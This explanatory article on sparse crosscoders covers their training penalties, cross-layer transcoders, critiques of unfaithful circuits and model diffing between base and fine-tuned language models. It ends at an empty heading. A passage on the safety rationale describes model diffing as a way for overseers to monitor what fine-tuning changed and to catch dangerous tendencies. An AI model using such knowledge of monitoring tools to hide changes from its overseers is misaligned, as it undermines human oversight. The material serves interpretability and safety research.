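# Sparse crosscoders and model diffing in Anthropic's interpretability research

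## What a crosscoder is and how it is trained

A sparse crosscoder is a tool for studying the inside of a neural network. It learns a single dictionary of features, each meant to stand for one concept, that describes several layers of a model, or several models, at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in October 2024 in a note titled *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They used it to follow features through the layers of a language model and to look for what fine-tuning had changed. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a general text predictor into, say, a chat assistant. Comparing the internals of two models in this way is usually called model diffing. They called the note preliminary and asked readers to treat it like results presented at a lab meeting, below the standard of their full papers.

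### Activations, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that this vector starts as the token's embedding. The layers add updates to it through attention blocks, which move information between positions, and MLP blocks, which are small neural networks that work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector usually has several thousand entries, and its value at one layer for one token is called an activation.

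The entries of an activation seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise, and for years the same seemed true of neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In the best-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three concepts with little confusion if their directions are 120 degrees apart and the concepts rarely occur together.

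Work from late 2026 has weakened this picture of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, has triggers that look unrelated, but it adds the same token, "John", for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Facts remain spread over many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image models. As a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the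 positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in one open language model have one main role. The companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, still reports some neurons with several unrelated roles.

The consequences for crosscoders are limited because most of them read the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own and is the sum of everything that earlier neurons and attention blocks wrote. A transformer has many more MLP neurons than residual-stream dimensions, so the vectors those neurons write cannot all be perpendicular. Even if every neuron had one clean meaning, someone looking only at the sum would still have to separate the neurons' contributions. Conversely, the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways in which a neuron can have several meanings without superposition.

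The neuron results do weaken the argument that interpretability needs a learned dictionary at all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of a trained dictionary. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model directly with the same neuron in the base model, without training anything. This comparison requires the two models' neurons to match one to one, as they do after fine-tuning but not when the models are trained separately. Model size may also matter. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model must keep about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to leave its predictions almost unchanged.

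The standard tool for unmixing an activation is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of decoder vectors, one per feature. In the notation of Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 follow-up from Anthropic, training minimises the average of

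$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{dec,i}\rVert .$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation, $W_{dec,i}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, and the double bars stand for length. The left-hand term measures the error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which keeps few features active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty must include the decoder length, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by halving every feature activation and doubling every decoder vector, without becoming any sparser.

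SAEs and crosscoders share the assumption that a concept is a direction and that a longer vector in that direction represents more of the concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. This shows that a direction need not have one meaning at every length. However, Hewitt optimised the vector for this purpose, so the result does not show that ordinary dictionary features behave in the same way.

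### What a dictionary for one layer leaves out

An SAE describes one layer of one model. Lindsey and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting more than that.

One motivation for crosscoders is superposition across layers. Each layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so two neighbouring layers work almost like parallel branches of a single wider layer. A model with more layers than a computation needs could split the computation of one feature between two layers. An SAE trained on either layer alone would then find only part of the feature.

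Another reason is that crosscoders could shrink circuits, the graphs researchers draw to show how features cause other features. Lindsey and colleagues imagined two features that persist through five layers and combine partway to form a third. Separate SAEs would produce thirteen features, most of them copies, with many arrows that only show a feature persisting from one layer to the next. An ideal crosscoder would produce three. A researcher could then trace an effect at layer 10 straight back to the layer 1 feature behind it, without following a chain of copies. Lindsey and colleagues warned that such an account probably differs from the causal steps the model actually takes.

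Crosscoders can also be used for model diffing. Researchers might check a new model by studying how it differs from one already in use, much as programmers review a new version of a program by reading the changed lines. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so researchers don't have to match up the two unrelated dictionaries that separately trained SAEs would give.

### The equations

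A crosscoder is an SAE modified to have separate encoder and decoder weights for each source, which can be a layer, a model or a checkpoint. It is trained with a joint reconstruction loss and a penalty summed over the sources. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) lists these changes and applies the method to checkpoints saved during a model's training.

Take a set of layers $L$ and a data point $x_j$, meaning one token in its context. Write $a^l(x_j)$ for the activation at layer $l$. The encoder computes

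$$f(x_j)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l\in L}W^l_{enc}\,a^l(x_j)+b_{enc}\Big).$$

$W^l_{enc}$ is the encoder matrix for layer $l$, $b_{enc}$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $f(x_j)$ is one list of feature activations for all the layers together. Suppose that two layers contribute 0.7 and 0.5 to some feature and its offset is −0.4. The feature is then active at 0.8, and this one number goes into the reconstruction of both layers:

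$$\hat{a}^l(x_j)=W^l_{dec}\,f(x_j)+b^l_{dec}.$$

Layer $l$ has a decoder matrix $W^l_{dec}$ and an offset $b^l_{dec}$. Column $i$ of the matrix, $W^l_{dec,i}$, is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at layer $l$. Each feature therefore has one decoder vector per layer, and these vectors may differ in direction and length. If the vector at one layer has a length near zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to that layer's reconstruction.

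Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\sum_{l\in L}\lVert a^l(x_j)-\hat{a}^l(x_j)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x_j)\sum_{l\in L}\lVert W^l_{dec,i}\rVert .$$

The 2024 note leaves out $\lambda$, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write it explicitly. The equations for comparing models are the same, except that $l$ indexes models instead of layers.

Two older tools, the SAE and the transcoder, are special cases of the crosscoder. With a single layer in $L$, the crosscoder is an SAE. If the encoder reads only one layer and the loss counts only the error at the next, it is a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts a component's output from its input. Other restrictions on which layers a feature can read and write produce causal variants, including the cross-layer transcoder.

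The most detailed public account of an early training run comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), who repeated Anthropic's model comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They ran the same text through both models and collected a pair of middle-layer activations for each of 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chat logs. They then trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on the shuffled pairs. They left out the token that opens each sequence because its activations tend to be abnormally large. They also labelled the chats with plain "User" and "Assistant" because Gemma's own chat format often broke the base model, although they suspected that some chat features fire mainly on that format's special tokens. The trained crosscoder used an average of 81 features per token and explained about 78% of the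 variance in each model's activations, so it could miss differences between the models that lie in the other 22%.

When the sources are layers, their activations can differ in scale, so Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations separately to make the layers count about equally in the loss.

### Why the penalty adds up the decoder lengths

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that a two-model crosscoder encodes and reconstructs exactly like an SAE trained on the two activations laid end to end. The difference lies in the penalty. Such an SAE would multiply each feature activation by the length of the whole double-length decoder vector, which for models A and B is

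$$\sqrt{\lVert W^A_{dec,i}\rVert^2+\lVert W^B_{dec,i}\rVert^2}.$$

The crosscoder uses $\lVert W^A_{dec,i}\rVert+\lVert W^B_{dec,i}\rVert$ instead.

Suppose that both models contain a concept, that it is active at strength 1 on some token, and that its decoder vector has length 1 in each model. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature or with two exclusive ones, each writing to a single model. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well. With $\lambda$ set to 1, their penalties are:

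| | Sum of lengths | Joint length |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 1 + 1 = 2 | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 |
| Two exclusive features | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The joint length gives a discount of about 29% for merging. The sum gives none.

The difference between the two penalties grows with the number of layers. In an 18-layer model, the size Lindsey and colleagues used for their layer experiments, a feature with decoder length 1 at every layer would have a penalty of 18 under the sum and about 4.2 under the joint length. Eighteen separate SAEs, each with its own copy of the feature, would have a combined penalty of 18. The sum therefore makes a crosscoder's loss directly comparable with the combined loss of per-layer SAEs, which was one reason the team chose it. A joint length would make the crosscoder look better simply because it penalizes the same description less.

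They also chose the sum to bring out features that belong to one layer or one model. If a feature's decoder vector has length 1 in model A and 0.1 in model B, keeping the shorter vector adds 0.1 to the penalty under the sum but only about 0.005 under the joint length, because √(1 + 0.01) is roughly 1.005. The sum pushes a short decoder vector with the same force until it reaches zero, while the push from the joint length weakens as the vector shrinks. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues confirm that summing leads to model-exclusive features and that a joint length does not. The sum can also remove a decoder vector for a concept that the model does contain, an error that Minder and colleagues later documented.

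Merging two exclusive features into a shared one doesn't lower the sum, so something else must lead a crosscoder to learn shared features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of the dictionary. A shared feature adds twice as much to the sum as an exclusive one, but it reduces the error in both models and takes up one place in the dictionary instead of two, which favors shared features when places are scarce.

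Lindsey and colleagues report that the joint length gives a better trade-off than the sum between reconstruction error and the number of features active across the whole model. They suggest it for work that needs neither layer-specific features nor a comparison with SAEs, but they used the sum in all the experiments in their note. Some later studies dropped the L1 penalty. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), for example, uses BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch.

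### When two features count as the same

Researchers had followed learned features across layers before crosscoders. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) pooled the activations from all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, and fitted one dictionary to them. A word's activations at layers 2 and 6, for example, had separate coefficients but shared the same dictionary directions. A feature was therefore the same at two layers if it had the same direction. One feature tracked the verb "left", as in leaving. At layer 0 it responded no more strongly to the verb than to other uses of the word, but by layer 4 its strength almost separated the verb from those other uses.

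In a crosscoder, a feature has one activation per token, shared across all layers, while its direction may change from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Yun and colleagues identify a feature by its direction, whereas a crosscoder identifies it by the data on which it fires. A concept whose direction changes across layers would need several entries in the dictionary of Yun and colleagues, but a crosscoder could represent it with one feature. The "left" feature fires on different tokens at layer 0 and layer 4, so a crosscoder would need at least two features to represent it. Only the crosscoder's criterion makes sense for comparing separately trained models, because there is no reason for the same direction to mean the same thing in both.

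The evidence on whether a feature keeps the same direction across a model's layers is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues saw many feature directions drift from layer to layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), which applied the approach of Yun and colleagues to SAEs, found that a feature tends to be active at only one layer on a single token. Drifting directions could explain this, but so could concepts that are themselves local to a layer. Correcting for known changes of basis between layers did not clearly make features persist across more layers. By contrast, Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning at most layers. These results are compatible because a vector can keep its meaning after a neuron writes it, while later layers add further vectors on the same tokens, changing the direction that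 a crosscoder learns for the feature.

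## Features shared across layers, and the link to transcoders

A concept can appear at several layers because it persists in the residual stream or because several layers build it together, which is called cross-layer superposition. Both occur in the example where Lindsey and colleagues reduced thirteen features to three. Two concepts persist through all five layers and account for ten of the thirteen features. The MLPs at the third and fourth layers jointly build the remaining concept, which accounts for one feature at each of the last three layers.

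### One crosscoder against eighteen SAEs

That example is hypothetical. To see whether a real model has this kind of redundancy, Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. The crosscoder and the SAEs had the same penalty weight. At each compute budget, the team searched for the best combination of feature count and training length.

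A crosscoder feature has weights at every layer, so training a crosscoder with 1,000 features takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with 1,000 features each, or 18,000 SAE features in total. To perform as well as the SAEs with the same computation, each crosscoder feature must therefore contribute much more than each SAE feature.

With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs, so many features at different layers must be near-copies of one another. But at large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

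The crosscoder compares better when the aim is to describe the whole model. The loss counts a feature again at every layer it writes to, but Lindsey and colleagues also counted the features active on a token across all 18 layers, counting each crosscoder feature once and each SAE copy separately. By this measure, the crosscoder used far fewer features at the same reconstruction error. In principle, a researcher could get the same result by grouping SAE features that fire together, but random variation between SAE training runs makes the copies hard to match.

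### How features change from layer to layer

In a random sample of 50 features, Lindsey and colleagues found that most had a decoder length that peaked at one layer and fell on either side. For some features the length fell abruptly, but for many it fell slowly and stayed substantial at most or even all layers.

Cross-layer superposition would produce a slow build-up, but the decoder lengths would look much the same if one layer computed the feature completely and the next amplified it. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that only further work, ideally tracing the circuit, could distinguish the two.

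Some features' decoder vectors kept a stable direction across the layers where the feature was strong, some turned gradually as the feature faded, and some changed direction rapidly even though the feature persisted through the whole model. Most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature stayed strong. If the residual stream only carried features forward, their directions would not change.

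A smaller crosscoder suggested a cause for the drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained it on the residual stream just before one MLP and on the output that the MLP writes back. It computed its features from the residual stream alone but used them to reconstruct both. The features fell into three clear groups based on how their decoder length was divided between the two: those present only before the MLP, those present in both places, and those present only in the output, which the MLP had newly computed. For features present in both places, the two decoder directions were only weakly similar on average, with wide variation. An MLP seems to pass on many features without really transforming them, but to write them along a different direction.

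This design also lets researchers see which earlier features a new feature is built from. The strength of each input is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the new feature's encoder vector. One new feature fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and each of its inputs fired on particular words of that kind. Lindsey and colleagues often saw this pattern of specific inputs and a more abstract output, but they did not measure how common it was.

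### Features that read only one or two layers

A feature's decoder lengths describe what it writes, but not what activates it. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of four small open models. They blanked out one layer of the crosscoder's input at a time and recorded how much each feature's activation changed. A feature's functional coherence is the sum of these changes divided by the largest. It ranges from 1, when only one layer matters, to 8, when all matter equally. If blanking one layer changes an activation by 80% and blanking each of the other seven changes it by 5%, the score is 1.15 / 0.8, or about 1.4.

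In a standard crosscoder, the average score was about 2, while the same calculation on decoder lengths gave more than 7. The typical feature therefore wrote to nearly all the layers but read from only one or two.

A low score is not necessarily a fault. A concept that persists across layers can be recognised at any one of them, and a feature that reads a single layer scores 1 even if it correctly writes to all eight. But the standard crosscoders also reconstructed activations less accurately than SAEs on all four models, and on three of the four their best single features were worse at sorting texts into categories.

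Demou and colleagues made two changes, which give factorized masked crosscoders their name. A standard crosscoder learns its weights for each layer independently. The factorized version computes every weight from three small matrices, one for the feature, one for the layer and one for the position in the activation vector:

$$E_{j,i,\ell}=\mathrm{Tr}\big(G^{(1)}_{j}\,G^{(2)}_{i}\,G^{(3)}_{\ell}\big).$$

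Here $E_{j,i,\ell}$ is the encoder weight of feature $i$ for entry $j$ of the activation at layer $\ell$, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The decoder has the same form. Because all features share the layer matrices, a training step that changes a feature at one layer tends to change it at others. The second change, masking, blanks each layer of the input with 5% probability on each token, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens then lack at least one layer, and a feature that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is missing.

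The two changes did different things. Factorization cut the reconstruction error by 25–50% and produced the largest gains in sorting texts, but left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking roughly doubled the coherence and gave back some of the sorting gains. On Gemma 2 2B, the average classification score (F1, out of 100) was:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Standard crosscoder | 51.2 |
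| SAE | 64.8 |
| Factorized crosscoder | 81.9 |
| Factorized and masked crosscoder | 73.0 |

So the better scores did not come from features that read more layers. Masking may still help produce features with clear meanings. In the masked version for Gemma 2 2B, high-coherence features fired on US states and cities or on verbs of advocacy, while low-coherence features fired on digits or closing brackets. A language model judge found 3,319 features with a clear meaning in that dictionary and 405 in the standard crosscoder, but the judge did not rate an unmasked version of the dictionary. All these results come from one training run per model, with BatchTopK in place of the L1 penalty.

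### Limiting what a feature reads and writes

The crosscoders so far are acausal. A feature can read layer 15 and write to layer 3, although the model computes layer 3 first. That is acceptable in a catalogue of concepts, but an account of how the model computes something has to run forwards. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried versions with restrictions:

| Type | What a feature reads | What it writes |
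|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

A strictly causal feature reads the residual stream that an MLP takes as input, so it predicts only what the model computes afterwards. A weakly causal feature also reconstructs the activation it reads.

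Weakly causal crosscoders were slightly more efficient with training compute than acausal ones and slightly less efficient than separate SAEs, but they needed dictionaries three to four times as large to match the acausal crosscoder's performance. Lindsey and colleagues thought that faster code for sparse decoders might make them more compute-efficient than SAEs. In another version, each feature could read from and write to only a window of neighbouring layers. The team hoped some window would keep most of the benefit with a fraction of the compute, but the loss changed almost linearly as the window grew from one layer to all 18. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same compute.

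Anthropic later used the weakly causal design to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. For *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder of this kind with 10 million features. Ten of its features track the number of characters so far in the line, each over its own range, such as 35–55 or 45–65. Others respond to the width of the previous line, the space remaining, or a next word that would not fit. The researchers had first tried to work without features, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

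The ten counting features are pieces of one continuous curve, which lies mostly within six dimensions of the residual stream. When Gurnee and colleagues changed the activation within those six dimensions, they changed where the model broke the line. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in nearly the same places, so the features do not depend on one particular training run. However, they make the mechanism look more complicated than it is, a problem that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

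### From crosscoder to cross-layer transcoder

A strictly causal crosscoder is a kind of transcoder. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that transcoders are useful for tracing circuits through MLPs. An SAE feature's effect on later features passes through the MLP's own nonlinear neurons, so it differs from one input to the next. A transcoder replaces those neurons, which makes the connections between its features much simpler.

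Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this into the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each feature belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ there:

$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^\ell_{enc}\,x^\ell\big).$$

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

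$$\hat{y}^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{dec}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

With per-layer transcoders, this sum has only one term, from layer $\ell$ itself. Training minimises the squared error in all the MLP outputs plus the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{dec,i}\rVert\,a^\ell_i\big),$$

in which $W^\ell_{dec,i}$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors laid end to end and $c$ is a constant. This is the joint length that Lindsey and colleagues had avoided in their crosscoder experiments. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strongly active adds little more to the penalty by growing.

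The number of decoder matrices rises steeply with depth. A 17-layer CLT has 153, compared with 17 for a set of per-layer transcoders. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released open software that makes it feasible for academic groups to train CLTs. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, using eight H100 GPUs.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well a CLT can stand in for the MLPs by replacing every MLP in the 18-layer model with the CLT's prediction. With their largest CLT, which had 10 million features, this "replacement model" had the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The CLT's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku,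 a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

The replacement model is wrong half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. So for each prompt they studied, Ameisen and colleagues added the CLT's errors back in and fixed the attention patterns and normalization at the values the original model had used. These corrections force the outputs to match the original model's exactly. The step is useful because it produces a graph in which each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.

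For instance, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a separate path through features for their first letter to a set of "say DAG" features. When the researchers suppressed the features for each word in the real model, the matching first-letter features weakened, as the graph predicts.

The cross-layer design shortens the paths in these graphs. For one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the input through features, without passing through error terms. For another prompt, it was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

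Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph cannot show why the model moved information from one token to another. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the letter "B" back to the correct option but not to the reason the model picked it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

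### When the shorter path is not the model's path

Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that jumping across layers could misdescribe the causal steps in a model. They saw each move, from neurons to SAE features and then to crosscoders, as a step further from the literal model, even when error terms make the activations match exactly.

Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, one path ran through seven Copenhagen features in a row, and the CLT reduced them all to features at layer 1, as it was designed to do. However, the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforcing each other. The CLT graph did not show this interaction. If it occurs in the real model, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism.

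Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that CLT training encourages such errors. They built a two-layer network by hand so that they would know its true mechanism. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Four neurons in the first layer look for differences, for example

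$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),$$

which is 1 when a is +1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. One neuron in the second layer adds up the four results and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

The researchers then trained a CLT on this network. Given enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the final answer directly. The real network cannot bypass its second layer in this way, since removing its second-layer neuron destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but they used a second-layer feature that took the intermediate results as input, as the real neuron does.

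Lange and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty, which uses the joint length. Giving an active early feature another decoder vector increases this penalty much less than activating a separate feature at a later layer. Training therefore tends to favor a shortcut from an early layer over a chain of intermediate steps whenever both give the right outputs.

They looked for signs of this in real language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the positive contributions in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders they built up steadily with depth.

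Their most detailed case is the MIT software licence, in which Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead. The CLT graph had no equivalent features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

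The toy network proves that a CLT can skip a real step, but its 16 possible inputs make a lookup table unusually easy to learn. The evidence from Gemma is weaker because nobody knows the true circuit. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may really have memorised the licence, in which case the per-layer transcoders would be showing steps that the model doesn't take. Anthropic built a toy problem, computing absolute values, in which ordinary transcoders diverge from the true mechanism, so per-layer transcoders are not a guaranteed reference.

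Readers of the post disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on values other than +1 and −1. Lange replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. For example, one might multiply by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. On this view, perfect outputs are not enough, because a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task.

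Ameisen and colleagues tested the error-corrected replacement against the narrower standard of correct predictions. They changed features in both it and the real model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A CLT graph therefore predicts a feature's effects more reliably a few layers later than in the model's final layers.

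Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix is a penalty that adds up the separate decoder lengths, as the original crosscoder's did. They had not tried it, but another reader had tried it on CLTs for the Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh may be part of the reason, because extra decoder length barely raises the penalty for a strongly active feature, however the lengths are combined. Another proposal, still untested, is to let each feature write only to the next five or so layers. In an 80-layer model, this would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. It would rule out the longest shortcuts, but it would also split any concept that really persists through the whole model into a chain of duplicate features.

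## Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

A crosscoder can cover the same layer of two models instead of several layers of one. Most such work compares a base model, the original text predictor, with a chat assistant fine-tuned from it.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were comparing neural networks long before crosscoders, often by calculating a single score for how similar two models' representations are. Researchers can tell from such a score that two models differ, but not which concepts differ. Other researchers looked for individual neurons that recur across models, such as curve detectors in image models.

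Lindsey and colleagues trace model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018, an interpretability group that included Chris Olah, later a co-author of the crosscoder note. An early public description appears in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a 2019 forum post by Evan Hubinger. The aim was to compare models systematically and describe their differences in terms of high-level concepts, so that someone overseeing a model's training could follow how it was changing. Olah commented that the post was pretty accurate.

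The safety argument for model diffing is that reviewing what changed in a model is easier than reviewing the whole model. This argument matters most for fine-tuning, since companies fine-tune most of the models they deploy. Lindsey and colleagues add that, according to many theoretical arguments about AI risk, fine-tuned models are more likely to be dangerous, especially after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others.

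The argument depends on fine-tuning changing the model fairly little, and there is some evidence for this. For instance, SAEs trained on a base model mostly still work on its fine-tuned version. The argument also depends on someone having checked the base model, because a harmful tendency that both models share will not show up as a difference.

### Measuring which model a feature belongs to

A two-model crosscoder gives each feature one decoder vector per model. The relative decoder norm is one model's share of their combined length:

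$$r_i=\frac{\lVert W^{ft}_{dec,i}\rVert}{\lVert W^{base}_{dec,i}\rVert+\lVert W^{ft}_{dec,i}\rVert}.$$

Here $ft$ stands for the fine-tuned model. If a feature's decoder length is 1 in both models, the value is 0.5. If the length is 0.1 in the base model and 1.9 in the fine-tuned model, the value is 0.95. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) puts the base model's length in the numerator, so its scale is reversed. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines a similar share for any number of models.

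The boundary between shared and exclusive features is a convention. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a feature exclusive if its value is above 0.95 or below 0.05, so one decoder vector is at least 19 times as long as the other. *Delta-Crosscoder* notes that standard training does not force features into either group. Researchers sort them afterwards by decoder length. The label can also be wrong, because Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the fine-tuned model when both models contain it.

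The relative decoder norm does not measure direction, so for shared features researchers also calculate the cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors. This similarity ranges from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones.

### What fine-tuning changed in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three obvious clusters: features only in the base model, features only in the fine-tuned model, and shared features. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, so about 99% of the features were not exclusive to either model.

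Some of the base-only features represented conversations unlike the ones Claude is trained to have. One fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant, and fine-tuning could plausibly remove or replace such a feature. Lindsey and colleagues said they had cherry-picked their examples, and they could not readily interpret most of the features exclusive to one model. They often found clear features when they started from a token of interest and looked at which ones were active on it, and they called the overall picture mixed.

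Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, which suggests that they represent the same concept and serve the same function in both. For a few thousand, however, the two vectors had very low or negative similarity. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but did not investigate this. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that such features often fire only in specific contexts and tend to respond to a single token.

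Kissane and colleagues found the same three clusters in Gemma 2 2B, and again most shared features were aligned, with a few exceptions. About 225 features were exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. One chat-only feature fires at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant begins its reply. A base-only feature seems to fire when the assistant starts to respond. A typical shared feature fires at the end of an acronym in parentheses and makes both models more likely to write the closing parenthesis.

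One reader of the replication pointed out that fine-tuning might have made the concept in the base-only example active all the time, rather than deleting it. The crosscoder could then represent the concept in the fine-tuned model with the constant offset $b_{dec}$, which adds nothing to the sparsity penalty, and would need a feature for it only in the base model.

### Comparing more than two models

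Lindsey and colleagues also trained one crosscoder on three models of different sizes, using ten evenly spaced layers from each, so every feature had 30 decoder lengths. They used nonnegative matrix factorization to describe each feature's list of lengths as a sum of four shared patterns. One pattern roughly covered the early layers of all three models, and another the later layers of all three. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. This suggests that larger models develop new kinds of representation in their middle layers, though the team had not yet looked at what the features involved represent.

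A crosscoder can also compare snapshots of a single model during training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia, a family of open models with public training checkpoints. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and more complex ones tended to peak later. The decoder directions also turned sharply around that step, and ended up nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones. The earlier direction may mean little for a feature that only forms at that point, because its decoder vector is still close to zero beforehand.

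### Fine-tuning the dictionary along two paths

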